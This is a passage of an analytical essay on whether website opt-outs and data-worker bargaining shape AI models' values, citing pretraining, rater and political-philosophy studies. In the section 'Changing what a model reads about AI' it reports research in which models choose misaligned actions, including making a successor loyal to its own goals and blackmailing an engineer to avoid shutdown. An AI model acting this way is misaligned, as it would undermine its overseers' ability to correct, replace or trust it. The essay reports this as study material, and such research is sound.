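A positive gap means that the model performs worse when the developer respects refusals. The size of the gap depends on the test, the model and the amount of training.

The team started with FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and removed pages from sites that were blocking any of about a dozen AI crawlers in January 2025. This cut the text by 8%. They then trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens from each version. Across ten standard tests of language and general knowledge, the model trained on all pages averaged 42.5% and the model trained on permitted pages averaged 42.8%.

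The researchers also removed 1,158 news publishers altogether, which cut the permitted text by another 4%. The average was 42.6%, partly because other sites republish news. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a run of 50 tokens with a New York Times article. Removing the sites that had opted out lowered that figure only to 0.267%.

The models were too small for some of these tests to reveal much. On one test with five possible answers, both models scored about 20%, the same as guessing. A larger model learns more from each article, so it might lose more without them. Fan and colleagues acknowledge they don't know how the gap changes with model size.

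Gaps appeared in more specialised tests. The model trained on permitted pages was worse at facts from tables and lists, and at spotting claims altered to mislead it. In another experiment, the team finished training a compliant model with or without the refused pages from one field. After 1.7 trillion tokens, adding pages from medical sites such as WebMD and JAMA Network raised the score on biomedical research questions from 61.4% to 63.0%, and on public health and science facts from 44.5% to 46.9%. Adding refused news pages brought no consistent gain. The medical sites had about ten times as much text as the news sites in this experiment, so some of the difference may come from quantity rather than subject.

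This fits the economic theory of substitutes, since a few publishers hold much of the medical literature. Medical publishers therefore have more leverage than newspapers, but the researchers who wrote the articles seldom do.

### A large model that respected refusals

The Swiss model Apertus, released in September 2025, used the same approach at a much larger scale. It has versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than 1,800 languages (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, *Apertus*, 2025).

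The Apertus team checked the robots.txt files of the most important English and non-English sites in January 2025 and applied those rules to pages that crawlers had collected since 2013. Web archives normally follow the rules that a site had when the crawler visited. If a newspaper first blocked AI crawlers in 2024, the team removed its older articles too. This filtering removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens. The team treated a missing or unreachable file as permission, so sites still had to opt out.

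Before post-training, the larger Apertus model understood language about as well as other open models of the time but knew fewer facts. The scores are average percentages:

| | Language understanding | Factual knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| **Apertus 70B** | 67.5 | 58.9 |
| **OLMo 2 32B** (Allen Institute for AI) | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** (Meta) | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| **Qwen 2.5 72B** (Alibaba) | 69.8 | 72.5 |

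After post-training, Apertus averaged 54.4% on coding and mathematics, compared with 74.6% for Qwen 2.5. The team points out that most of the other models had additional reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards correct answers.

These scores can't show how much the refusals reduced Apertus's performance, because the models also differ in size, languages and training methods, and nobody trained a second Apertus with the refused pages included. The small controlled experiment by Fan and colleagues is better evidence of that effect. Apertus shows that a developer can respect refusals, including late ones, and still train a large and useful model.

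### What fairness and truthfulness scores measure

None of these projects tested whether withholding work changed a model's opinions. Fan's group used the test closest to politics, based on claims examined by the fact-checking site PolitiFact, but it measures how well a model distinguishes true claims from false ones.

Mímir's "Fairness & Truthfulness" category combined a test for bias about characteristics such as race, religion, gender and occupation with a test of whether a model repeated common misconceptions. Protected text lowered the score from 53.5 to 51.0 in the models trained from scratch, but raised it from 51.3 to 54.6 in those that started from Mistral. The newspaper model scored 48.0, the nonfiction model 56.5, and the original Mistral model 64.9, which was higher than any model the team trained. Each version was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to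 chance.

Even a reliable difference would reveal little about opinions. The test measures standards that most people would accept for any model, so it can't measure how well a model's answers represent people's opinions. If one model's answers always favored more oil drilling in Norway and another's always opposed it, both could avoid stereotypes and misconceptions equally well and receive the same score.

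The Apertus team made many of its choices about values in post-training. It separated about 73,000 prompts on controversial subjects from 381,000 others, and trained the model to answer the controversial ones in line with a "Swiss AI Charter" of 11 principles. Another model, Alibaba's Qwen 3, scored how well possible answers followed the charter. In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, on average 97% of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. That is encouraging, but principles such as preventing harm and using verified facts are easy to support. The survey didn't measure agreement with Apertus's answers.

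Many of the answers used in this stage came from Llama and Qwen models. If those models had been trained on work that website owners kept out of Apertus's pretraining, that work could still have influenced Apertus indirectly.

### Politics in the training data

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied opinions more directly in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, comparing three families of open models with their training text. They classified sampled documents by political leaning and by position on eight policy issues, including migration, welfare and the environment. They then asked the models about 239 statements from European voting guides, using 72 wordings of each statement and repeating each wording 30 times.

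Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 in pretraining data and 4.5 to 6.3 in post-training data, although a smaller share of the post-training documents was political. The models' positions closely matched their training data, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. For the OLMo 3 model, the correlation was about 0.91 before post-training and rose to 0.96 after its first stage.

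The evidence that models acquire most of their politics in pretraining is weaker than these correlations make it look. Each correlation is based on only eight issues. The pretraining collections are also so similar, with an average correlation of 0.96, that a model would probably match a collection it had never trained on nearly as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues say that their results don't establish causation.

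Although the collections had been filtered in different ways by their developers, they all leaned in the same political direction overall. Refusals that remove a few percent of the text are therefore unlikely to reverse a model's position on a major issue, though they could make it stronger or weaker.

### Changing what a model reads about AI

The clearest controlled experiment on values, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), concerns how an AI system should behave. It trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in their training text about AI. The first used ordinary web text. For the second, the team replaced most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, with repeats of other text. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly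 for the other.

The team then described thousands of situations to each model and offered two possible actions. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or to its own. The second choice is "misaligned", meaning that it conflicts with what the developers intend. On the main set of questions, the models chose the misaligned action at these rates before post-training:

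| Text about AI | Misaligned choices |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% |
| Most of it removed | 31% |
| Extra examples of bad behaviour | 51% |
| Extra examples of good behaviour | 9% |

Removing text can therefore change the values a model expresses. The removal was about as large as the one in Fan's experiment, but it took out most of the training text on one subject. Owners who opt out remove pages on many subjects, while other people's pages on those subjects remain. A group of writers would have to control most of the writing on a topic, including the copies, to have a similar effect.

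Adding synthetic examples of good behaviour cut misaligned choices by 36 percentage points, compared with 14 for removing text. The examples also cut the rate from 40% to 6% on questions for which the team had written no matching documents. If writers withheld all their work on a subject, a developer might be able to replace its influence with documents that another model wrote.

Developers already do something similar. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic researchers trained models on synthetic documents about the company's constitution, which sets out how its model Claude should behave, and on stories about admirable AI systems. In a fictional test where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't about blackmail, so the model hadn't simply memorised the right answer.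 In a separate experiment, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns from post-training. They gave models documents about different specifications of how a model should behave, followed by identical training on examples of good behaviour. The models could adopt different values depending on which specification their documents described.

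These results show that training text used before post-training can shape a model's values. But the synthetic documents were written to shape values, while a court report or a guitar review contains very little about how an AI system should behave. None of the three experiments measured views on questions such as taxation or abortion.

### How much survives post-training

Tice's experiment gives a rough idea of how much of pretraining's influence can last through post-training. Before post-training, the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained with good examples differed by 36 points in how often they chose misaligned actions. Both then went through the same post-training on millions of conversations. Afterward, with a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the first model chose misaligned actions 34% of the time and the second 9%. The remaining 25-point difference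 was about 70% of the original.

That figure is probably higher than it would be for a commercial model, because the safety examples in this post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test concerned deception and power-seeking. Tice and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch. After post-training, the model trained on extra examples of bad behaviour also did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so a pretraining document doesn't always affect the final model in the direction one would expect.

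Post-training can have a much larger effect when it addresses the right problem. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude on conversations in which it advised people about ethical dilemmas. Just 3 million tokens of these conversations cut the average rate of misaligned behaviour in three fictional tests from 22% to nearly zero. Training on 30 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the tests, but gave less attention to ethical reasons, reduced it only to 15%.

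One proposed explanation for Claude's earlier misbehaviour is that its safety training hadn't covered situations where it acted on its own, so it fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. This seems plausible, and it would explain why pretraining had a large lasting effect in one experiment while post-training nearly erased the problem in the other.

If so, withheld work has the least influence on the values that developers care most about. Suppose refusals shifted a model's answers on immigration by 3 points before post-training. If 70% of the effect survived post-training, as in Tice's experiment, the finished model's answers would differ by about 2 points. If the developer also trained the model specifically to present both sides of the immigration debate, the difference might disappear.

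Withholding work could affect a model more on subjects that developers overlook. A developer may write careful guidance on abortion but none on a dispute over fishing rights in one Norwegian fjord. If two local newspapers published nearly everything written about that dispute and both refused to let developers train on their work, the training data would contain much less about the arguments. The model might then give inconsistent answers, or repeat the view of whichever side had its own website.

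### An experiment that could settle it

A better test would combine Fan's real refusals with Tice's controlled training and Ceron's questions about politics. Researchers would pretrain models on four versions of the same collection:

- all the text
- the text without pages whose owners refused
- the text without an equally large random selection of pages on the same subjects
- the text without refused pages or copies of them on other sites

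The random removal is needed because training on less text may change a model's answers regardless of who wrote the missing pages. The difference between the second and third versions is the effect of the refusals. The fourth would show how much republishing hides that effect. Each version would need at least three training runs so that researchers could tell a real difference from chance.

They would then give all 12 models the same post-training, with principles covering only half of a list of contested subjects. Before and after this stage, the models would answer moral dilemmas and several hundred questions from a national opinion survey, in many wordings. If refusals changed the answers before post-training but afterwards changed only those on subjects without principles, developers' choices would override the effect of withheld work on the subjects their principles covered. If refusals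 still changed the answers on both halves of the list, people who withhold their work would have a more lasting influence on a model's values.

The experiment would take a large but manageable amount of computing time. Each of Tice's training runs took about 20,000 hours on an Nvidia H100 chip, so 12 would take about 240,000. Mímir used 270,000 hours in total, on a mixture of chips. The models would have to be at least as large as those in Ceron's study, and preferably larger, because several of those gave weak or inconsistent answers before post-training. If a small model answers questions about taxation inconsistently, researchers can't tell whether a newspaper's refusal changed its answers.

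## Studies of the people who rate and write examples for models

Writers have little influence over a model's values, partly because developers can use post-training to override what a model learned in pretraining. The data workers who write and rate answers for post-training probably have more, because there are far fewer of them and developers train the model directly on their judgements. Experiments confirm that training on different raters' judgements can produce different models. But raters usually follow guidelines that somebody else wrote, and their unions have so far bargained mainly over pay and job security.

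### How ratings become behaviour

Developers use raters' comparisons to train a reward model, which scores any answer, and then train the chatbot to score highly. If several people compared the same answers, developers combine their judgements before training the reward model. Each score is a single number, so it mixes helpfulness, honesty and whatever else influenced the raters, as the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* explains.

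This process can turn a modest majority among raters into near-unanimity in the model. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to give answer A or answer B to a question about rent control, and 60% of raters prefer A. By the scoring formula in the first section, A's score exceeds B's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. In the standard theory, training multiplies the odds of A over B by e^(0.41/β), where β sets how closely the model must stick to its earlier behaviour. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the results are:

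| Raters who prefer A | How often the trained model gives A |
|---|---|
| 45% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 55% | 88% |
| 60% | 98% |
| 70% | over 99.9% |

Developers often stop training before it gets this far. Still, changing who the raters are should matter a lot when they are almost evenly split and very little when there is a clear majority.

### What the rater decides and what the guideline decides

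Suppose the court reporter is rating two answers about rent control. One recommends it, and the other gives the arguments on both sides. She supports rent control, but she has to follow a guideline to prefer balanced answers on contested policies, so she picks the second. A colleague who opposes rent control would pick that answer too. Their own views would affect their choice only if both answers were balanced and the guideline didn't determine which was better.

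In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. If a rater extends the designers' judgement, her job is to guess what they would choose, and they can overrule her when they disagree. If she provides evidence, perhaps about a medical fact or about what her community finds offensive, they have reason to reconsider their view. If she has authority, her choice counts because she belongs to a group that represents the public, and the designers have reason to follow it even if they think it is mistaken. Companies seldom say which role they intend, but their quality checks can suggest it. A company that tests raters against answers its own staff have marked is using them to extend its staff's judgement.

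Checks on raters' work discourage dissent, because a rater who needs the money will tend to choose what she thinks the checker would choose. According to testimony in AlgorithmWatch's *How Algorithmic Systems Govern Kenya's Content Moderators*, workers could lose pay for missing their targets even when the content was complex and unclear.

Guidelines still leave raters some discretion. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, its raters agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons, while people choosing at random would agree on half. Some of the disagreement was probably about values, though haste and hard questions also cause disagreement. A few raters also help write the rules. The Nation (2025) describes a worker at GlobalLogic, a Google contractor, who graded and rewrote answers and drafted instructions for training Google's products.

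### A survey of American data workers

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on a survey of 160 American data workers and interviews with 15 of them, conducted between April and July 2025. The Alphabet Workers Union, which organises at Google's parent company and its contractors, produced the report with its parent union, the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity. They recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to respond. The report is also inconsistent in places, giving the share of independent contractors among respondents as 19% in one passage and 23% in another. It is better evidence of the problems raters face than of how common those problems are.

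The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year if they had work every week. About a quarter relied on public assistance. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for that time. At the median wage, someone with 29 paid hours and eight unpaid hours of waiting averages $11.76 an hour.

Many respondents had little control over how well they did the job. Among those with time targets, more than half said the targets were often too short for accurate work. Only 14% found it completely clear what they had to do to stay in good standing. One GlobalLogic rater said the company told staff to ask Gemini, the Google model they were helping to train, when they didn't know a fact, rather than research it. A rater with five minutes to compare essay-length answers may well choose the one that sounds more confident.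 That would make the model less accurate but wouldn't obviously shift its political leaning.

Employers had asked 70% of respondents to sign a consent form for sensitive material. Most said they could opt out or change projects, but 11% said they would lose their jobs if they didn't sign. One worker at Telus, another contractor, said that anyone who opted out might find no other tasks available. Raters also can't refuse work because of its purpose if they don't know what the purpose is. One had labelled satellite images without learning what the client wanted them for.

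Of the respondents, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. One respondent had rated tasks about rating AI. Others disagreed, including a senior rater who thought AI could never truly replace their skills.

### What data workers' organisations have won

Google's American raters won their first raise in 2023, from as little as $10 an hour to $14, with a promise of $15 by the end of the year. In 2024 a team at Accenture that writes Google's help pages became the first group in the Alphabet Workers Union to win a full contract. The contract guarantees remote work, 30 days' notice of layoffs and six weeks' severance pay. It also bans software that monitors keystrokes and mouse movements, so it would rule out the kind of recording that Meta introduced in 2026.

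The contractor employs these workers, but Google is the client, so the union wants to negotiate with both. In April 2026 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that Google was a joint employer of the Accenture team and had illegally refused to bargain (Bloomberg Law, *Google Can Challenge Joint Employer Status After NLRB Ruling*, 2026). Google denies that it employs them. Both sides asked federal appeals courts to review the decision (Bloomberg Law, *Google Tries for Circuit Lottery Win in NLRB Joint Employer Case*, 2026).

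In Kenya, ten data workers formed a collective at the end of 2023. They wanted a trade union but found it difficult to start one, so they founded the Data Labelers Association in early 2025 (WageIndicator, *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers*). The association called for fair pay, mental health support and better conditions, and 339 people joined in its first week, according to Computer Weekly's *Kenyan AI workers form Data Labelers Association*. By June 2026 it had 1,100 members. WageIndicator's *Life After Meta* (2026) mentions one improvement since then: the contractor CloudFactory has begun to offer three- and six-month contracts on new projects.

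Meta ended its contract with Sama, a Nairobi company, and more than 1,000 people lost their jobs. Around that time, the association and WageIndicator, which compares wages internationally, surveyed 57 data workers. Most earned at least the minimum wage for similar jobs, but only two in ten men and none of the women earned enough to cover their living and working costs.

Job cuts have also weakened organising in Europe. Staff at Covalen, a Dublin company that moderates content and trains AI for Meta, went on strike in January and May 2026. They wanted union recognition and more than the statutory redundancy pay. CWU's *Workers at outsourcing firm Covalen to take strike action* (2026) gives the statutory amount as two weeks' pay per year of service, capped at €600 a week, plus one week. About 300 jobs had been cut in an earlier round, RTÉ reports, and around 720 more were at risk by May. Meta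 had announced in March, according to RTÉ's *Strike action at outsourcing firm Covalen begins*, that AI would reduce its need for outside moderators, so a strike would put less pressure on the company.

In Barcelona, a subsidiary of Telus laid off 2,062 people who moderated content for Meta, on terms the main unions accepted. According to The Straits Times' *Meta in Spanish lawsuit over mass content moderator layoffs* (2026), a smaller union, FIST, has asked a court to cancel the layoffs, alleging retaliation. More than half of those laid off had begun legal action over alleged pay discrimination.

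German workers have elected works councils at TikTok, Telus and the outsourcing company Majorel. Dachwitz (2026) reports in *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* that a new network, Data Workers United, held its first meeting in late November 2026 and plans a global congress for autumn 2027. Participants said confidentiality clauses often stop data workers from discussing their work, so some don't know how to find colleagues to organise with.

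None of the gains above gives raters a say over the guidelines they apply.

### Whose opinions models express

If raters' own views had a strong effect, post-training should move a model's opinions towards theirs. An early test came from Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*. They put 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys of Americans to nine models, and compared the probability a model gave each option with the share of people who had chosen it:

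alignment = average over questions of 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1).

Here *N* is the number of options, and *W* is the average number of steps the model's answers would have to move along the scale to match people's. A perfect match scores 1. Suppose people split 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% between four options running from "a great deal" to "not at all". A model that always gives the most popular answer scores 0.67, while one that picks at random scores 0.83. A low score can therefore mean that a model's answers vary too little, even if it agrees with the largest group.

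Santurkar and colleagues found that OpenAI's models trained on human feedback represented Americans less well than its base models, which had only been through pretraining. These scores show how closely two of them matched different groups:

| Group | Base model (davinci) | Trained on feedback (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|
| **Very conservative** | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| **Liberal** | 0.774 | 0.721 |
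| **Income under $30,000** | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| **Income of $100,000 or more** | 0.777 | 0.708 |

The match worsened for every group, but least for liberals and people with high incomes. The later model typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option, roughly as the rent control calculation would predict.

OpenAI's known raters were mostly young and well educated, with almost nobody over 65, and the models represented people over 65 poorly. The raters may not be the cause, because the base models also represented older people poorly, and nobody had rated their answers. A model that AI21 Labs trained on feedback stayed close to the company's base models. OpenAI also built text-davinci-003 on a different base from davinci, so feedback wasn't the only difference between them.

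Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) avoided that last problem in *Emulate or Estimate?* by comparing three recent open models with their own base versions. They asked 59 economic questions from a Pew survey in interview form, and another model sorted the replies into the survey's categories. Every base model's answers were closer to the public's than those of its post-trained version. Converted to Santurkar's scale, the average score was about 0.85 before post-training and 0.79 after. Two of the three post-trained models matched the public less closely than an even spread of answers would have. When the researchers asked the models to speak as members of groups such as Democrats or Protestants, the post-trained models roughly doubled the real differences between groups, while the base models shrank them to about 70% of their actual size.

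The post-trained models were generally better at predicting how the public would answer, and Claude Opus 4.6 was the best. So a model can predict people's answers without giving the same answers itself. The survey is from 2019 and covers one subject. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison on the leading companies' models because those companies don't release the base versions.

Results on other measures are more mixed. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, in *POW* (2025), measured the default political position of 27 models and the range of positions they would express. Newer models from most companies leaned further left and more liberal by default but would express a wider range. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a finding by Poole-Dayan and colleagues that models covering more of the legitimate viewpoints on a question tended to be less politically neutral. Somebody has to decide which viewpoints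 count as legitimate, and *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the people who propose and judge the viewpoints shape what such a test measures.

### Raters of different backgrounds

Opinion surveys can't separate the effect of raters from that of guidelines, because post-training involves both. Studies that record who gave each rating come closer to doing so. For the PRISM dataset of 2024, Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 models and score their answers from 1 to 100. The ranking of the models depended on who was in the sample. But participants chose their own topics, so people from different countries often scored answers to different questions.

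Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues followed in 2025 with a study of 15,000 people in five countries, whose preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models did. If both answers shown to a rater reflect the same values, a rater with different values can't express them by choosing between the two. The researchers therefore had the models produce more varied answers, then collected almost 200,000 comparisons.

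Also in 2025, Dalia Ali and colleagues collected 27,375 ratings of models' answers from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated answers as 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27.9% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44% more so than White participants did. When the researchers trained models on each group's ratings, the models behaved differently from one another. Keeping raters' disagreements in the data reduced toxicity about 53% more than resolving them by majority vote did.

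These effects are sizeable, but they concern tone and offence, so they don't show how far raters could move a model's answers on tax or abortion. Differences may also be smaller among raters whom one company has selected and instructed. OpenAI tested whether reward models trained on the choices of some InstructGPT raters could predict the choices of others. The models were right 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. Replacing individual raters would have changed little, probably because OpenAI had picked them partly for their agreement with its own researchers.

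### Would bargaining by raters change a model's values?

Better pay and longer time limits would probably make ratings more careful, but they wouldn't give raters any more say over what counts as a good answer. Bargaining could change a model's values only if it affected who does the rating, which rules raters follow or what happens when raters disagree.

Unions are poorly placed to change who does the rating, because they represent people the employer has already hired and want those people to keep their jobs. A panel that represented the public would need random selection and, presumably, regular replacement, which would conflict with job security. A contract with one American company would also cover only some of the raters. SOMO, a Dutch research organisation, found that 20 of 30 companies supplying data work to big technology firms had headquarters in the United States, but that much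 of the work took place in poorer countries.

A say over the guidelines would matter more, since one sentence about balance can override thousands of raters' opinions. If the client writes the guidelines, the contractor may be unable to grant this, so the case against Google matters to raters as well as to the Accenture team. Even if Google has to bargain, it could argue that the guidelines are a product decision and therefore a permissive subject. The union would have a stronger claim to negotiate over training, time limits and discipline for "wrong" ratings, and it could also ask for the right to discuss the guidelines publicly. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) studied OpenAI's public documents and concluded that companies disclose too little about the rating process for outsiders to judge how well it serves people with different values.

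A right to refuse tasks would protect raters' consciences but could remove their views from the data, much as a newspaper that blocks crawlers removes its reporting. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer an answer that helps an employer monitor its staff, and 40 prefer one that declines. If half of the 40 refuse the task on principle, the majority rises from 60% to 75%, and the model becomes more willing to help. A right to record dissent without losing pay would keep those views in the data, provided the developer used the dissenting ratings. Ali's results suggest that including them could noticeably change a model.

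Raters' bargaining power also depends on how easily a developer can replace them with AI, which can't strike. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) includes prompts that tell a model it is an "expert summary rater" and ask it to output 1 or 2. Such prompts replace the guidelines a human rater would follow. The developers of Apertus, the Swiss model, likewise used another model's scores to train it on its charter.

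Developers still need some people to check these AI raters. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* recommends comparing automated judges with human ones, particularly on viewpoints unfamiliar to the automated ones. If such checking becomes the main human job, a few specialists could have more influence over a model than thousands of raters do now, while most of today's data workers would have little left to bargain with.

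## Does workers' consent make a model's values legitimate?

Suppose a developer met every demand the unions have made. It asked writers and performers before training on their work, paid them well, and let its raters turn down any task. Its own staff could still decide alone how the model should answer a question about abortion. Political philosophers have long asked what gives governments the right to rule, and their work is a useful place to start in judging whether the workers' agreement would make that decision more legitimate.

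### Consent and silence

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody can gain political authority over them without their consent. Few people formally agree to obey a government, so Locke added that they can consent tacitly, even by travelling on a country's roads. David Hume objected that we might as well say a man carried aboard a ship asleep consents to the captain's authority by staying, though he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

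The American philosopher A. John Simmons accepts Locke's principle but thinks hardly any citizens of real states have consented. He argued in 1979 that silence counts as consent only if people know they are being asked to agree, have a reasonable period in which to object, and can object easily and without serious harm to themselves. A committee meets these conditions if the chair proposes a new date, asks for objections and waits.

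Opt-outs from AI training usually don't make a model's values legitimate, because a website owner's silence is poor evidence of agreement, even where European law treats it as permission. Most of the artists in one survey had never heard of robots.txt, a file for opting out, and many couldn't have edited it anyway. Developers had already trained models before most owners knew there was anything to object to.

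In a later essay, Simmons separated justification from legitimacy. A state is justified if it is worth having, perhaps because life without it would be worse. It is legitimate towards a person only if she has given it the right to rule her. Similarly, a well-run gym can be good for the neighbourhood, but that doesn't entitle it to charge people who never joined. A model with admirable values might therefore be worth building even if its developer had no right to choose those values for everyone.

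### The authorisation argument

The most direct argument from workers' consent to legitimate values has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Using people's work without their permission wrongs them.
2. Developers trained their models on a great deal of work without permission.
3. A wrong done in building something taints the maker's authority over it.
4. Developers therefore lack legitimate authority over the values of those models.

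Most people seem to believe something like the first premise. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compared the views of the public with those of AI practitioners. It found that 90% of the public opposed letting companies train on public data without the copyright holders' explicit consent, and 4% were in favour. Among practitioners, 64% were opposed and 31% in favour. But the question was about copyright holders, so a publisher's agreement would meet the consent requirement even if nobody had asked the reporter.

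Locke's theory of property has the same limitation. He thought people own their labour and whatever they mix it with, but he also wrote that the turf his servant cut belonged to him. By that reasoning, a staff reporter sells her articles along with her labour, much as she does under US law. Locke's theory gives more support to freelancers and bloggers.

Opponents of the first premise argue that nobody needs permission to learn from published work. A trainee reporter may read rival newspapers for years, learn how to structure a court story, and owe the rivals nothing. Facts and ways of writing belong to everyone. If learning required permission, established writers could shut out newcomers, and critics would need the goodwill of the people they criticise. A permission rule might also leave AI to the few companies that could afford the licences. On this view, authors who publish their work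 accept that others will learn from it, and it shouldn't matter whether the learner is a person or a program.

The best reply is that people published their work with certain expectations. A blogger in 2010 expected people to read her posts, and perhaps a search engine to send her more readers. A trainee who learned from her would eventually become one more competitor, while a model can do the work of thousands of people at once, so accepting the trainee doesn't commit her to accepting the model. This seems right, but it shows only that publishing doesn't give permission for every later use. It doesn't show that training requires permission, because payment or job protection might address the harm instead.

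The third premise is harder to defend. One developer could train on pirated novels and then let a randomly selected citizens' assembly decide how its model should handle contested subjects, while another could license every novel and let its chief executive decide. The first developer would owe the novelists compensation, but it would have the better claim to have chosen its model's values legitimately. Anthropic agreed to compensate authors for pirated books, and it would be odd to conclude that the agreement gave the company more authority over how Claude discusses abortion.

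A defender of the premise could answer that a fair procedure can't cure a continuing injustice. If conquerors seize land and then hold free elections on it, the former owners still have a grievance against the new government. This argument has some force where developers still profit from work they had no right to take. It makes righting that wrong a condition of legitimacy, but it doesn't help anyone decide what the model's values should be.

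### Payment without a veto

Some people think fair terms matter more than permission. They argue that millions of people contribute to a model, so it would be unworkable to let each of them block it, but workable to give each a right to a fair share of the proceeds. On this view, a bargain could be just even if it gave nobody a veto.

The philosopher Iason Gabriel describes a way to test such a bargain in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). He borrows John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own beliefs or position in society. Gabriel suggests that people choosing this way might oppose large gaps between those who benefit from AI and those who lose out, and might give priority to the worst off.

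This reasoning supports paying or protecting writers whose jobs AI threatens, but it gives less support to a veto over training. Someone behind the veil might turn out to be a court reporter, but she might also be a patient whose doctor relies on a model trained on medical journals. She would probably still want a veto over digital replicas, since an imitation of her face or voice affects her far more than the use of one article among billions.

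Payment without a right to refuse resembles compulsory purchase, in which a government takes land for a railway and compensates the owner. But a legislature authorises the purchase, a court can review the price, and the railway is supposed to serve the public. A company that copies people's work first and offers money later has none of these justifications. The French law that gives journalists a share of licence income comes closer to having them, because an elected parliament passed it and an independent commission can set the share.

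A fair price may also depend on someone being able to refuse. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) cites the legal scholar Katharina de la Durantaye for the view that compensation requires consent, opt-in and control. The economics of data supports this, since a seller gets almost nothing if the buyer can ignore them. But a union or a commission can hold the power to refuse on behalf of many people, so fair terms don't require each person to have a veto.

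Even a generous payment gives the recipient no say over the model. *What's Democratic About 'Democratizing AI'?*, by Acosta-Navas, Kugelberg and colleagues, criticizes technology companies for using the language of democracy without considering how to ensure collective governance. Sharing AI's benefits widely is different from sharing control of it. Le Monde's journalists receive a bonus from the OpenAI deal, which is fairer than receiving nothing, but the bonus gives them no say in how ChatGPT answers.

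### A say for those whose judgement a model absorbs

The argument for giving workers a voice starts from the fact that models learn people's judgements about what is true, relevant or well put. If people have a claim to some control over how others use their judgement, workers should help decide how models behave. *Position* (2025), which proposes a "Right to AI", goes further and argues that people should own and manage data collectively because society produces it together.

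But supplying text doesn't mean endorsing a model's conduct. A court reporter who quotes a murderer's excuses and a novelist who invents a persuasive bigot both help a model understand cruelty without approving of it. Even a reporter who signs a licence agrees only to the use of her articles. She usually signs before the developer has written the principles that will guide the model, so she can't have consented to them.

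More detailed permissions would help a little. *Yes, But Not Always* argues for an opt-in that lets creators distinguish between uses. For instance, a writer might allow her work to train a translation tool but not a system that imitates her style. But no licence could list every contested question a chatbot will face, and the developer might revise its principles a month after it was signed.

Contributing to something also doesn't usually give anyone a vote on how it governs other people. The bricklayers who build a parliament have no more say over its laws than other citizens do, though they can refuse to work on unsafe scaffolding and perhaps refuse to build a prison. Similarly, a newsroom union could use the kind of bargaining that Vincent and colleagues propose to keep its archive out of a surveillance product. That would give its members a real say over how their work is used, but it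 wouldn't entitle them to decide how a model discusses immigration with everyone else.

Raters have a stronger claim to a say in the rules because the company asks them to judge the model's answers directly. But applying a guideline gives them no better claim than the rest of the public to decide what it should favour.

### The people who live with the model

Some democratic theorists would give a say in a decision to everyone whose interests it affects, and others only to those it binds by force. On either view, the people who supplied a model's training data are a small or badly chosen part of the group that should decide. SAG-AFTRA, for example, represents fewer than one in 2,000 Americans. A pupil in Nairobi who learns history from a chatbot has at least as much at stake in its answers as a Hollywood actor does.

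The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich doubts that even the people affected need a direct say. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, gives five objections to widening public participation in AI decisions:

- AI does not create the kind of power that needs public participation to make it legitimate.
- Participation duplicates institutions that already govern AI.
- It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices of its own.
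- It is morally short-sighted, because the public overlooks some problems and creates others.
- It is the wrong response to the injustices that lead people to demand it.

He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

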